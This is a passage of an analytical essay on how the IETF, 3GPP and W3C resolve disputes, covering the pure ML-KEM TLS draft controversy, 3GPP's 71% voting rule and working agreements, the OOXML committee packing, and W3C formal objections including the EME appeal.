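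Wouters, the Area Director who reviewed the chairs' judgement, upheld it. He had taken a position on its central point months earlier, in April 2025, when he wrote to Bernstein before any formal appeal that the "basic flaws" Bernstein alleged did not exist. The Steering Group had defended that message as an attempt to save Bernstein time by showing how the Area Director would approach an appeal. Wouters' earlier position does not make his review wrong, and he explained his reasoning and published the names on both sides.

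In January 2026, the IAB (2026) answered a further appeal, finding that the Steering Group had acted within its discretion in handling the complaints, and declined to intervene. Bernstein did not accept the outcome. In a complaint on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), he called the claim of consensus "fake" and alleged that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, was trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography. Wouters had rejected a related argument about government-dictated algorithms, because ML-KEM was selected through a public, international competition that NIST ran over several years. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but Bernstein's allegation is about why some participants want to drop the classical component, which the competition did not settle.

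### From adoption to publication

The argument continued after adoption. Before a working group sends a draft to the Steering Group, its chairs usually issue a "last call" for objections, and this draft needed three. The table below draws on Wouters for adoption, the chairs' summary to the IETF list for November 2025, and Ivezic for the last round. The February figures are rough estimates from an Internet-Draft whose aim was a formal study of pure ML-KEM's security in TLS.

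| Call | Question | Support | What the chairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Adopt the draft? | 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent | Declared consensus |
| November 2025 | Publish it? | The largest group wanted it as it stood; many wanted changes; a few wanted no publication | Found no consensus and asked the author for changes |
| February 2026 | Publish the revised draft? | About 21 for, about 25 against | Later held another last call |
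| June and July 2026 | Publish the next revision? | "Roughly 7/10" among established participants and experts | Declared rough consensus |

The November result is the best evidence that the chairs were not simply counting responses. More people wanted the draft published unchanged than wanted either alternative, but the chairs sent it back, mainly because many participants wanted a clearer statement on how pure ML-KEM compares with the hybrids. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for a report on the formal analysis of the protocol, said the revised draft resolved his technical objections, although he recorded no opinion on publication. Other critics were not persuaded, including the cryptographer Tanja Lange, who wrote in July that none of her concerns had been addressed.

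Adoption also narrowed what opponents could argue about. In February, Nico Williams, who had argued against adoption, told another opponent that people who had wanted a different result at adoption could not now hold up publication. If other participants took the same view, the adoption decision, which the chairs had justified by interest in the work, also settled whether the IETF would have a pure option. Opponents could still press for warnings and corrections. A stricter test at adoption would have forced the group to answer their main objection in April 2025, before participants could use the existence of an official draft as an argument for finishing it.

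By the summer of 2026 both sides were accusing each other of recruiting supporters. On his campaign page, Bernstein (2026) asked readers to join the mailing list and send a message against publication. He accused the NSA of packing the discussion with supporters, and cited an employee whose first message to the list supported the draft. A participant in the email thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* replied that this employee had long attended IETF meetings, and that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of newcomers who joined only to object. The security researcher Peter Gutmann (2026) argued that the IETF votes but calls it something else, and that both sides had tried to stack the result.

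The chairs responded by looking separately at established participants and people with demonstrated expertise, which produced the figure of seven in ten. This makes it harder to sway the result by recruiting people, but under RFC 7282 the chair instead asks new arrivals for their reasons and disregards those who have none. The same principle applies however new or credible the objectors seem. Sorting people by experience returns to counting them, with the chair deciding whom to include. A formal vote in 3GPP needs 71%, so "roughly 7/10" could pass or fail there.

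Hours after the declaration on 19 July, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team for post-quantum cryptography, asked the chairs for their numbers and how they had weighed the responses. Salowey replied that the messages were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release further analysis. The chairs made two additions to the text, one explaining that the "not recommended" marking means the IETF takes no position on the method's suitability, and one about handling random numbers. They also cited requests from other standards bodies, including 3GPP, for a stable document to refer to.

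The Steering Group opened an IETF-wide last call on Connolly's *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2026) on 30 July, with comments due by 13 August. The document was still a draft in September. If the IETF approves it, it will appear as an Informational document, while the hybrids are on the standards track.

### Whether appeals can correct a chair

Critics of rough consensus usually object that it presents the chair's decision as the group's. The TLS case partly supports this. Turner and Salowey decided that interest was enough for adoption, that more support was not enough in November, and that seven in ten was enough in July. Each decision is defensible, and Ivezic, who is critical of the counting, thinks the group reached a defensible answer. But another pair of chairs could have read the same messages differently, and no participant could have used the rules to prove them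 wrong.

Publishing the figures would only partly help. A breakdown of the seven in ten would show who had been included, but not whether the group had dealt with the fear of a future break. Under RFC 7282, the chairs have to explain why they consider each main objection answered, or why the group could reasonably go ahead without accommodating it. Ivezic finds this explanation missing from the record of the July decision. With it, a reader could disagree with the chairs on a particular point.

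Defenders of the system answer that any participant can appeal. Under the IESG's rules for appeals (2025), participants have two months to challenge a decision. If the Steering Group refuses to process an appeal, it must give a reason, and the refusal can also be appealed. An appeal did get Bernstein a written review of the adoption decision, but the process is better suited to finding procedural errors than to correcting poor judgement. To decide whether the chairs misjudged consensus, a reviewer must read the whole debate again, and may well be inclined to defer to people who followed it for months. Appealing to the IAB helps even less, because it has the final word on whether the IETF followed its procedures but cannot make decisions that belong to the Steering Group.

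Appeals also take work. According to BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector*, a participant must identify which message counts as the decision, write to the right chair, and keep enough of a record to show an attempt to settle the matter locally. The Steering Group's current rules also require an appeal to arrive as text in an email, make sense without links to outside sites, and contain no legal claims. An appeal that breaks any of these rules will not be processed at all. The Steering Group published them on the day it denied Bernstein's first appeal over the draft. Some of the rules should save everyone time, but first-time appellants are more likely than veterans to break them.

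Few people file appeals. The IETF's list of appeals to the Steering Group has 58 entries from November 2002 to July 2026, or about two and a half a year. Bernstein filed 11 of them, all since December 2024, and JFC Morfin filed 13, so two people account for about 40% of the total. Many of the entries concern matters other than a working group's consensus, such as suspension from a mailing list. The low number could mean that chairs usually judge well, or that most people who lose an argument think an appeal is not worth the trouble.

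The list does not give outcomes, so it cannot show how often appeals succeed. In *Appeal records*, Harald Alvestrand reported that of the first three appeals the Steering Group recorded, one succeeded, one failed and one was withdrawn. He also noted that the record left out appeals to individual Area Directors. Those appeals are the most likely to deal with a chair's reading of consensus, and if an Area Director persuades a chair to reopen a question, there may be no record of it outside the working group's mailing list.

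## Voting and working agreements in 3GPP

Unlike the IETF, 3GPP has a defined membership, so it can hold a vote when a group fails to reach consensus by informal means such as a show of hands. Under the current rules, in force since 13 January 2026, the chair decides whether to call a vote or declare a working agreement, a tentative decision that stands unless a member challenges it in time.

### The 71% rule

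A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass, not counting abstentions. If 100 members vote, 30 opponents can therefore block it. Supporters who abstain make a proposal easier to block. For example, if 150 members are entitled to vote and 32 oppose a proposal, it passes with 118 votes, or 79%, when everyone votes. If 50 lukewarm supporters abstain, it gets 68 of 100 votes and fails.

The chair must ask a yes-or-no question, phrased positively, such as whether the group shall approve a specification or stop a work item. The wording matters because a yes requires 71% of the vote. If the chair asked whether the group should *not* approve a specification, the opponents would need 71%, and 30 supporters could defeat 70 opponents.

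When a group must choose between options A and B, the chair splits the choice into two questions and decides which to ask first. The group votes on the second option only if the first fails, so the order can affect the result. Suppose 45 of 100 members prefer A, 55 prefer B, and all prefer either option to no decision. If the chair asks about A first, B's supporters can safely vote no because the group will still vote on B. A fails with 45 votes, short of the 71 it needs. A's supporters must then accept B or leave the matter unsettled, and B passes if 16 of them vote yes. If the chair asks about B first, B's supporters face that choice instead, and A passes if 26 of them vote yes.

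The option that comes last has an advantage only if members believe they will get no further chance. Committed supporters may still reject both options and go on negotiating. A member who thinks the chair has ruled wrongly on a vote can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, but the ruling stands during the appeal.

### Earning and keeping a vote

Each group keeps its own voting list, and each member on it has one vote. A member gets onto the list by attending meetings. It can vote at the second face-to-face meeting it attends, as long as it has not missed three in a row in between. It can also qualify by attending three consecutive meetings of any kind, including online ones. It loses its vote if it misses three face-to-face meetings in a row, or two meetings in a row of which at least one was online. A member can therefore keep its vote in a group that always meets in person by attending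 every third meeting.

In *Procedures for the New Age*, Hayes, who chairs the 3GPP group that maintains the rules, describes attendance as the way a member shows commitment to a group. Hayes was writing after the pandemic had moved meetings online and left some companies unable to qualify to vote. 3GPP let online attendance count, but made it slightly harder to earn a vote that way. From March 2022 it also paused formal votes for two meetings of each group so that those companies could qualify first. In 3GPP's *Voting Rights Analysis*, a collection of members' comments, one company called online attendance substantially inferior as proof of commitment and wanted an open check on newly acquired voting rights.

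At a face-to-face meeting, a member can carry proxy votes for up to five others, with a letter of authority for each, so one delegate can cast up to six votes. 3GPP does not allow proxies in online votes, which stay open for at least 18 hours to suit every time zone.

A vote at a meeting also needs a quorum of 30% of the voting list. The formula in Annex H counts votes that members cast in person, but counts proxies only from members whose own delegates have checked in. Article 26 excludes all proxies, so the two provisions do not quite match. 3GPP revised the annex in 2024 and may have left the older sentence in Article 26 unchanged.

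With 100 members on the voting list, a quorum is 30 votes, and 22 of those 30 are enough to pass a proposal. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so opponents who expect to lose could in principle abstain together to keep turnout below 30%. A group can also vote by correspondence over 30 days, which requires no quorum.

### The cap on corporate groups

Each 3GPP member has one vote, but subsidiaries can hold their own memberships, so one company can have many votes. Samsung, for example, commented on online attendance through Samsung R&D Institute UK. In 2023, 3GPP decided to limit each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with at most 8 through any one partner body. A group therefore needs memberships in at least two of the seven partner bodies to reach 16. 3GPP built the limits into its voting software in February 2024.

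3GPP's change history records the decision without a reason, but the likely problem was that a company could gain votes by registering more subsidiaries and sending a delegate to two meetings for each. A note in the rules acknowledges that large companies with several memberships find proxies useful for coordinating their positions. The limit per partner body stops a company from reaching 16 by registering all its subsidiaries in one region. The cap also came in a year when members used formal votes to overturn three working agreements, which may have made them more alert to how votes were distributed, though that link is a guess.

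Even with the cap, a large group can block many proposals, because a proposal fails if more than 29% of the votes cast are against it. The table assumes that every other member who votes is in favour.

| Votes against | Who could cast them | Largest ballot they block | With one more supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One corporate group, through one partner body | 27 votes (19 in favour, 70.4%) | 20 of 28, 71.4%: passes |
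| 16 | One corporate group at the cap | 55 votes (39 in favour, 70.9%) | 40 of 56, 71.4%: passes |
| 32 | Two corporate groups at the cap | 110 votes (78 in favour, 70.9%) | 79 of 111, 71.2%: passes |
| 48 | Three corporate groups at the cap | 165 votes (117 in favour, 70.9%) | 118 of 166, 71.1%: passes |

Two corporate groups with 32 votes between them can block any proposal on which up to 110 members vote, even if all the others support it. To pass their own proposal in a ballot of 110, they would need 79 votes, 47 of them from other members. The voting cap therefore limits a company's ability to pass a proposal much more than its ability to block one.

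Keeping 16 votes is fairly cheap for a company that already sends a team. A delegate can represent only one member at a given meeting, but the rules let an employee of one subsidiary represent another. If each of the 16 memberships is represented at every third face-to-face meeting, the company needs five or six delegates at each meeting. Three of them can cast all 16 votes by using proxies. A small company with one membership needs one delegate at every third meeting and gets one vote.

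The cap also relies on companies to declare their own corporate groups. 3GPP treats a member that declares nothing as its own group, although the Project Co-ordination Group is supposed to oversee the declarations.

### How a working agreement works

A chair can use a working agreement when a clear majority wants one approach and a small minority keeps objecting. 3GPP added the procedure to its rules in 2009.

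1. The chair declares the working agreement and records it in the meeting report.
2. The group carries on as if it had agreed, while 3GPP posts the working agreement on its website.
3. Any organisation that disagrees can challenge it by telling the chair of the group that would hold the vote. The deadline is seven days before the next meeting of the working group or of its parent technical specification group, whichever comes first. 3GPP skips a meeting that starts less than 14 days after the declaration.
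4. If nobody challenges it in time, 3GPP confirms the working agreement and closes the issue.
5. If somebody does, the group votes at that meeting. The working agreement survives if at least 71% of the votes cast are in favour. If it falls short, the group reverses every change that relied on it and goes back to looking for consensus.

A working agreement lets the majority go ahead without a vote unless an objector demands one. In an ordinary dispute, objectors have no such power, and the chair might not call a vote. If a vote is held, supporters need 71%, the same share they would need without a working agreement. Since 2020, these votes have needed no quorum, so a decision can still be overturned when few members vote.

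The rules do not define "small minority", so chairs must judge what counts as one. A company also has only a week to decide whether to challenge its rivals publicly if the next meeting starts exactly 14 days after the declaration. 3GPP listed one security agreement on 30 May 2023 and set the deadline for objections at 5 June.

### What happened to 60 working agreements

A November 2024 copy of 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements*, the public list, has 60 entries. The oldest dates from August 2011.

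| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it in time, so it stood | 37 |
| The parties settled on a compromise | 7 |
| Opponents withdrew their objection or challenge | 7 |
| Members confirmed it by vote | 4 |
| Members overturned it by vote | 5 |

Entries 20 and 21 contain the same text, a 2018 decision about the grid of frequencies on which a 5G phone searches for a network. Counting them once leaves 59 working agreements. Members confirmed three by vote, and the chair's decision stood as declared in 47 (80%).

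Members overturned five of the eight working agreements that reached a vote. This is poor evidence that chairs generally misjudge their groups, because challengers have little reason to force a vote unless they expect to get the more than 29% they need to win. But in those five cases the opposition was too large to count as a small minority, at least by the time of the vote.

One such case, in March 2019, concerned the reference signals that 5G phones use to measure the radio channel. The radio plenary, the technical specification group that supervises the radio working groups, approved three changes by working agreement over the objection of two companies. At the next plenary, the changes failed to get 71% of the vote. The two companies may have won over members who had stayed quiet in March, or other members may have abstained. The two companies' subsidiaries could also have voted, since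 3GPP had no cap on such votes at the time. In three of the five defeats, a working group's chair had declared the working agreement, and the parent group, which has a different voting list, rejected it.

The count of eight votes may be too low. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, a separate list of ballots, links to results for working agreements 39, 63 and 65. The public list of working agreements records a withdrawn challenge for 39 and compromises for the other two. 3GPP may have opened those ballots and then dropped them, or members may have voted and still settled. If all three votes took place, the total is eleven.

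A small minority can include large companies. Qualcomm was the only named objector to working agreements about radio requirements in 2011 and 2014, and both agreements stood because nobody challenged them in time. Nokia Siemens Networks and Broadcom each objected to one in 2012, which also stood for lack of a timely challenge. Where the list gives numbers, the majorities were large, at 12 companies to 2 in one case and 18 organisations to 2 in another. Both would have comfortably passed the 71% voting threshold if everyone had voted as they had spoken.

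When members disagree about a number and none can prove theirs right, a group may calculate a compromise from their proposals. In June 2014, a group working on GSM radio averaged all the companies' proposed figures, then averaged the result with the second least stringent figure (entry 9). For example, if the proposals were 10, 12, 14, 16 and 23, with higher numbers being more lenient, the first average would be 15, the second least stringent figure would be 16, and the group would adopt 15.5.

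Averaging limits what a company can gain by exaggerating. If the company that proposed 23 had asked for 33 instead, the result would have risen by only 1, to 16.5. Exaggerating still helps a little, so a company that expects the group to average has reason to start from an extreme position. The average may also be a value that no engineer would have chosen. Under Resnick's principles for the IETF, the group would have to answer the reasons behind each figure, which an average does not do. Nobody challenged the average in this case, and averaging is easier to defend for a tolerance, where a slightly higher or lower value may work almost as well.

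### Why formal votes are rare

3GPP lists about 160 ballots between March 2021 and May 2025. All but 17 were elections of chairs and vice-chairs. Those 17 came from groups responsible for the core network, system architecture and services. None came from the radio groups, which take up more than half of all delegates' meeting time in Baron and colleagues' data. Six of the 17 were in pairs that 3GPP labelled as a first and a second question, as the rules require for a choice between two options.

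Many meetings have nothing to vote on. The agenda of 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #109*, in September 2025, listed no documents under its standing item for challenges and technical votes. A 3GPP chair can also find consensus despite an objector and note the objection in the report, so the 59 working agreements are only some of the cases in which a group went ahead over an objection. According to *What a plenary is*, an online guide to 3GPP, the draft report of the equivalent meeting in June 2026 had no vote counts, but noted after one decision that "Qualcomm objected to this decision".

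The possibility of a vote can still affect what members agree to, as a dispute over 6G channel bandwidth shows. Channel bandwidth is the width of the spectrum that a device uses at once. A wider channel carries more data but needs more complex hardware that uses more power. *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026), from the wireless research company Ofinno, describes a working agreement on bandwidth that the chair of the radio performance group declared in February 2026. On the network side, a 400 MHz channel looked feasible and preferable for sending data to phones, but most makers of phone chips preferred 200 MHz.

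The working agreement was challenged, and the question went to the radio plenary in Fukuoka in March. After long debate, the plenary agreed that the standard would support both widths for data sent to the phone, with 400 MHz optional for the phone. For data sent from the phone, the working groups would study channels of up to 200 MHz and leave 400 MHz to a later release. The plenary then cancelled the vote. Ofinno thinks a ballot would have forced companies into public positions and hardened their disagreement, although the rules allow a secret ballot in exceptional cases.

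Both sides had reason to avoid a vote. Supporters would have lost the working agreement entirely with 70% of the votes, and challengers would have lost the argument with 29%. If both sides had known the numbers in advance, they would have had even less need to vote. Challengers with more than 29% could have demanded a concession, and those with 29% or less would have given up. On this view, votes happen mainly when the two sides disagree about how much support each has. The seven compromises on the list fit this explanation. The absence of votes in the radio groups may fit it too, since firms with valuable patents and products at stake have good reason to estimate support carefully.

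The 37 unchallenged working agreements are harder to interpret. Some objectors may have decided that they could tolerate the majority's choice. Others may have expected to lose a vote, or run out of time or patience. 3GPP also puts some pressure on members not to object. In a February document for a radio working group's meeting, 3GPP (2026) encouraged members "only to sustain objections as a very last resort". A company that needs its rivals' support on its next proposal may take that advice even when it still thinks the group is wrong. Resnick would call this capitulation, but 3GPP closes the issue when the deadline passes.

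### Recruiting voters: the OOXML ballot

The result of any percentage-based vote depends on who is on the voting list, and members can try to change that list before a ballot. The best-known example is from outside 3GPP. In 2007, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were deciding whether to adopt OOXML, Microsoft's format for Office documents. INCITS, a US standards body for information technology, asked its technical committee V1 to recommend a US position by 17 July.

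Updegrove (2007), in *How the Game is Played*, relays an account by Rob Weir, who worked for IBM, which opposed the format. V1 had seven voting members at the start of the year and 26 at the vote in July. Sixteen had joined in the last month, and many of the newcomers were Microsoft's business partners. Fourteen of the 16 voted to approve the format with comments. Of the original seven members, Microsoft voted to approve it and the other six voted to disapprove. Weir had an interest in the outcome, but a reader of Updegrove's blog found an archived membership list from October 2006 that also had seven names, including IBM, Microsoft and Sun.

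V1 voted on approval, disapproval and abstention, each with comments, but none received the two-thirds majority it needed to take a position. It sent INCITS a long list of technical comments without a recommendation.

The newcomers did not win approval, but they blocked disapproval, which would have passed by six to one if the original seven had voted alone. With 26 members, a two-thirds majority meant 18 votes, so any nine could stop a recommendation, and newcomers cast 14 votes to approve. The two-thirds rule is meant to protect minorities, but it also means that blocking a decision takes fewer recruits than winning one. Updegrove accepts that anyone with an interest should be able to join such a committee, but sees a drawback in that those with the most at stake are the most likely to join. Packing a committee can also be illegal. Updegrove mentions the American *Allied Tube* case, in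 which companies that had packed a committee against a competitor were found to have broken antitrust law.

3GPP's attendance rule would have kept many of V1's late arrivals from voting. A company cannot vote in a working group until its second meeting, and one that joins a month before a ballot will usually have attended only one. A campaign could avoid this by starting earlier, and the cap on votes per corporate group would not stop it. 3GPP defines a corporate group as companies that share consolidated financial statements, so Microsoft's business partners would each have had a vote.

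## Formal objections and appeals in the W3C

Someone who loses an argument in a W3C working group can file a formal objection. People outside the group then decide the matter, and the objector is entitled to a written answer. Unlike objectors to a 3GPP working agreement, they cannot force a vote. W3C chairs may record a decision despite dissent, so formal objections are the main protection against a chair who does so too readily.

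For most of the W3C's history, its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web and founded the consortium, ruled on formal objections, however many members supported the decision being challenged. Even so, a lone objector could have a lot of influence. CPO Magazine reports that when the W3C's Privacy Interest Group asked for the power to block specifications it thought would harm privacy, 24 members voted in favor and only Google voted against, which the magazine treats as a veto. Formally, an objection only sent the matter to the Director, so one opponent's ability to block a decision depended on how willing the Director was to overrule the objection.

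In 2023, after about two years of trials, a new body called the W3C Council took over the Director's role. The process in force since August 2025 changes some details but keeps the structure set out in W3C (2023).

### From objection to ruling

Anyone can file a formal objection, including people who belong to no member organisation. They must identify the decision and give reasons, and they should propose changes that would satisfy them. The staff then try to settle the matter. W3C's guide to the procedure requires written evidence that the objector has withdrawn the objection, and the settlement must not provoke new ones. A changed specification goes back to the working group, and a changed charter to the members who reviewed it.

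If talks fail, the staff write a report for the Council. The report describes the decision, the objection and the attempts to settle it, and may recommend a ruling. The Council can still try to broker an agreement. Otherwise it upholds the objection, which cancels the decision, or overrules the objection.

The objector has to persuade the Council. According to the guide, someone who merely argues that a decision is "bad for business" should not expect the Council to do the research. A Council that looked for arguments itself would work more slowly and attract more disputes. The rule favours organisations that have the resources to document their case, although the guide also tells the Council to consider views that may have been under-represented in the group.

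The Council must publish its reasons and "should" address each argument in the objection. "Should" is weaker than "must" in W3C's rules, so a report that skips an argument is not automatically invalid. A report lists the participants but may not identify who held which view. If the Council upholds an objection, it can suggest a remedy, but the group responsible designs the new proposal.

### Who sits on the Council

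The Council consists of the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group (TAG) and the chief executive or a delegate. W3C forms a new Council for each case. The Council had 21 members in the original design. Berners-Lee is a life member of the TAG, but he is not on the Council under the 2025 process.

W3C (2023) explained in its design notes why it rejected simpler arrangements. Nobody seemed likely to have both the ability and the standing to replace Berners-Lee. Putting every objection to a vote of all members would turn each one into a political campaign. The staff could not decide objections alone because they lacked the community's authority and might put the consortium's funding ahead of the right decision.

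The Council's potential members receive a list of reasons why each of them might be unsuitable, and they vote on whether to dismiss anyone. A simple majority of those not abstaining decides, and nobody votes on their own case. The Council has no recusal, but potential members can give up their seats for a strong reason, such as an employer's ban on serving.

W3C gave two main reasons for not leaving withdrawal to individuals or an automatic rule. If people decided for themselves, the most scrupulous would withdraw and the others would stay. An automatic rule would have to define an interested party, and in a large company it is hard to say whether every colleague of an objector counts as one. According to the notes, members with a stake in the early cases deliberately held back, but the discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot check W3C's account. In the IETF, by contrast, Connolly,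 who wrote the pure ML-KEM draft, stepped aside from judging consensus on it.

The 2025 process moved a little towards recusal. If the TAG or the Advisory Board made the decision in dispute, the people who belonged to it at the time must abstain when the Council votes. They can still take part in the discussion, according to *Process CG Update* (Le Hégaret, 2025), a presentation by a W3C staff member who co-chairs the group that maintains the process. Councils try to decide by consensus and vote only if that fails, so these members may have more influence than the voting rule suggests.

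When a Council does vote, a simple majority decides, and the chair breaks ties. Two members with the same employer who vote the same way count as one. 3GPP caps the votes of corporate groups for a similar purpose, but allows up to 16.

Two procedures avoid a full Council. In the "unanimous short circuit", the potential members adopt the staff's recommendation without deliberating. Until 2025, all of them had to vote in favour. According to PPC Land, at least 80% must now vote in favour, with none against, in a vote lasting at least two weeks. The potential members can also delegate a case to the W3C's board, an officer such as its lawyer, or named staff. Delegation needs twice as many votes in favour as against, and the potential members cannot reverse it.

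### What the Council has decided

W3C's public index lists ten formal cases, shown here from oldest to newest. A statement is a document that the consortium as a whole endorses but that is not a technical standard.

| Decision in dispute | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web Payments Working Group | Charter | Staff recommendation adopted by short circuit |
| Privacy Working Group | Charter | Staff recommendation adopted by short circuit |
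| Private Advertising Technology Working Group | Charter | Delegated to the chief executive |
| Ethical Web Principles | Statement | Remaining objection overruled |
| Federated Identity Working Group, adding digital credentials | Charter | Objection overruled |
| RDF-star Working Group | Charter | Objection overruled |
| Privacy Principles | Statement | One objection settled, the others overruled |
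| Vision for W3C | Statement | Objection overruled by short circuit |
| Vibration API, second edition, as an obsolete standard | Specification | Objection upheld |
| Digital Credentials, citing a paid ISO document | Specification | Objection overruled |

The one successful objection opposed a plan to retire the standard that lets websites make a phone vibrate. No objector has yet persuaded a formal Council to stop new work.

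The index leaves out objections that the staff settle by changing a text, because these never reach the Council. One success in ten cases therefore does not show that objections are usually futile. In the remaining cases, the objector turned down every compromise offered or wanted something that nobody could offer. The Council also has reason to respect a decision that a working group reached by consensus, and the guide tells it to do so.

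The staff's report seems to matter a great deal. In at least six of the ten cases, the Council decided at least one objection as the staff had recommended. The staff may judge these cases well, or they may recommend what they expect the Council to accept. Either way, an objector probably has a better chance of changing a decision during the staff's mediation than afterwards.

Half of the formal cases concern charters, as do four of the five earlier experimental cases. The index gives no results for the experimental cases. Members therefore mostly use formal objections to dispute whether the W3C should take up a subject, a question that Charter Refinement may now settle earlier. Neither of the two formal cases about specifications was a choice between rival designs. Such conflicts seem to end inside the working groups, without reaching the Council.

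### The Privacy Principles

The TAG wrote the Privacy Principles as general guidance on how websites and browsers should treat personal data. In December 2023 a W3C member filed a formal objection, which Le Hégaret published the following month without the member's name. The member argued that companies compete on privacy, as WhatsApp and Signal had done to attract users, and that the differences between the two dominant browser makers' privacy protections could disappear if both adopted the same principles. The member also argued that browsers would take on a larger role to the detriment of their users, and wanted the W3C to take the document down until it had dealt with these points.

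The argument about browsers has some merit, because competitors who agree on how to treat customers can end up competing less. But principles can also set a minimum that browsers may exceed, and a W3C statement is not binding. The objection did not explain why companies would stop offering more privacy than the document recommends.

The dispute then spread to the charter of the Privacy Working Group. According to Le Hégaret (2024), an objector wanted the W3C to settle its antitrust policy before any further discussion of privacy. The potential Council members adopted the staff's recommendation by short circuit.

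Two further objections came in September 2024, when members reviewed the Privacy Principles as a proposed statement. One objector repeated the competition argument and asked for "legislative suggestions" in the document. The other, on behalf of publishers and the advertising industry, criticised particular passages, including one that treated billing advertisers as ancillary to what a visitor wants from a website. The objector replied that this billing pays for the content.

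According to Lafon's (2024) staff report, the second objector met some TAG members to seek a settlement, and the drafters proposed several changes. They merged one about how publishers earn money but later reversed it, and they never merged another about billing. Lafon made no recommendation on the second objector's objection. He advised the Council to overrule the competition objection, because a previous Council had already resolved it in the Privacy Working Group case and because proposing laws was outside the document's scope.

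That earlier case had ended in a short circuit, in which no Council deliberates. When the competition argument reached a full Council, the Council received advice that the argument had already been answered in the earlier case, even though no Council had deliberated on it then. The Council could still have examined the argument afresh, but the objector had reason to feel that each stage relied on another.

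In May 2025, the publishers' objection was "resolved by consensus", according to Le Hégaret's notice, and the Council overruled the competition objection, as Le Hégaret (2025) reported the same day. The Council also overruled a third objection, which a member had raised in April against the revised text. The document became a statement two days later, according to W3C's *Privacy Principles publication history*. TAG members sat on the Council that ruled on objections to the TAG's own document, since the rule requiring authors to abstain did not take effect until August.

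The objector who complained about particular sentences got a settlement, but the one who wanted the whole document withdrawn did not. Members can compromise on wording, while the claim that the W3C should not write about privacy at all leaves little room for compromise. The third objection shows a drawback of such bargaining, because each revision gives other members new text to object to. In October 2025 the process group was still looking for a rule on objections that arrive when a Council has nearly finished (Jacobs, 2025, *Minutes*).

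### Private Advertising Technology

A parallel dispute concerned a working group that was to develop ways for websites to show and measure advertisements with less tracking of individuals. 51Degrees, a British company that sells software for identifying the devices that visit a website, was one of the objectors to the group's charter in the 2022 review. The company called the charter part of "a mosaic of actions" by parties seeking to interfere with competition through standards bodies. It also disputed the charter's assumptions about sharing data between websites, and argued that W3C discussions had affected the market before anyone had drafted a standard.

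The potential Council members voted to hand the decision to the W3C's chief executive. W3C gives no reason in its index, but they probably did so because a charge of anti-competitive conduct creates legal risk for the consortium and many Council members work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

Delegation solved that problem but created a possible conflict of interest, because the staff draft charters and send them to the members for review, and the chief executive heads the staff. W3C's design notes had rejected letting the staff rule on objections because they might be biased and lacked the community's authority. A Council report must also give a rationale, whereas the delegation rule in the 2023 process requires only that the staff tell the Advisory Committee who will decide. W3C did issue a decision in this case, and the group went ahead. By November 2024, the publishers' objector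 in the Privacy Principles case was citing the group's work as a promising example.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

The most serious test of the W3C's handling of dissent came in 2017, while Berners-Lee still ruled on objections. It concerned Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that lets a web page play encrypted video using a decryption program supplied with the browser. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification. Streaming companies wanted to show licensed films without add-on software such as Flash or Silverlight, and film studios wanted protection against copying.

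The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and W3C member, led the opposition. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking a technical lock on copyrighted work, even for some purposes that would otherwise be lawful. The EFF feared that companies would use the law against security researchers who found flaws in the decryption programs, or against people adapting video for disabled viewers. It offered to drop its opposition if W3C members promised to use such laws only against people who had also broken another law, such as by infringing copyright. The members did not agree on that promise.

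In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections. He had argued in a blog post that February that browser makers would support encrypted video whether or not the W3C standardised it, and that a common interface was safer for users than add-ons. His argument is a good reason not to reject EME, which the main browsers already supported, but a weaker answer to the EFF's compromise, which would have allowed the technology and restricted only lawsuits. Companies might have taken EME elsewhere if the W3C had insisted on the compromise, but nobody tested this.

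The EFF then appealed to the Advisory Committee, a right no W3C member had used before. An appeal needs the support of 5% of the committee to trigger a vote. The committee voted 108 to 57 to uphold the decision, with 20 abstentions. W3C published EME as a standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

Excluding abstentions, 65% of the votes supported EME, the W3C's most divisive standard. That was enough because the W3C's rules required opponents to win a majority to overturn the decision. EME would have failed with the same votes in 3GPP, where a specification needs 71% support.

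The appeal showed how large the opposition was, but by then members could only accept or reject the decision, not add the promise about lawsuits. In an open letter announcing the resignation, the EFF's Cory Doctorow complained that EME's supporters had refused to compromise even on protections for researchers. The EFF continued to challenge section 1201 in a lawsuit it had brought in 2016. By leaving the W3C, it gave up its seat on the Advisory Committee and its vote in any later appeal, but it could still file formal objections as an outsider.

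Members can now appeal Council rulings too, but low turnout makes an appeal harder to win. PPC Land reports that an appeal fails if fewer than 5% of members vote. Between 5% and 15%, supporters must outnumber opponents by more than three to one, and between 15% and 20%, by more than two to one. Above that, a simple majority is enough. If 40 of 360 members voted for or against, the appeal would need 31 votes. Turnout in the EME vote was about 40%, so a simple majority would have been enough, and the EFF would still have lost.

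### What an overruled objector gets

The Digital Credentials case of 2026 shows that an objector who loses can still gain from a reasoned answer. The specification lets websites request identity documents, such as a driving licence stored on a phone, through the browser. It relies on part of an ISO standard that readers have to buy. The objector argued that this would make the specification harder to review and implement, and that the W3C would lose one of its few chances to press for free access if it accepted the reference.

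The Council unanimously overruled the objection. W3C (2026) explains that removing the reference would exclude licences that governments already issue in this format, and that developers might fall back on less secure links between apps. However, the Council agreed that a paid reference "remains a problem" and allowed it only as a narrow exception. Marcos Cáceres, one of the specification's editors, had given up his seat on the Council. The ruling came about four months after the objection.

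The Council also recommended a general rule that references should be free to read unless no free document can provide an essential function. Working groups asking for an exception would have to say who could no longer review or implement the specification. They might also have to check at each later stage whether the exception was still necessary. Some Council members would have preferred simply to endorse the staff's report, which would also have overruled the objection but with fewer of these recommendations.

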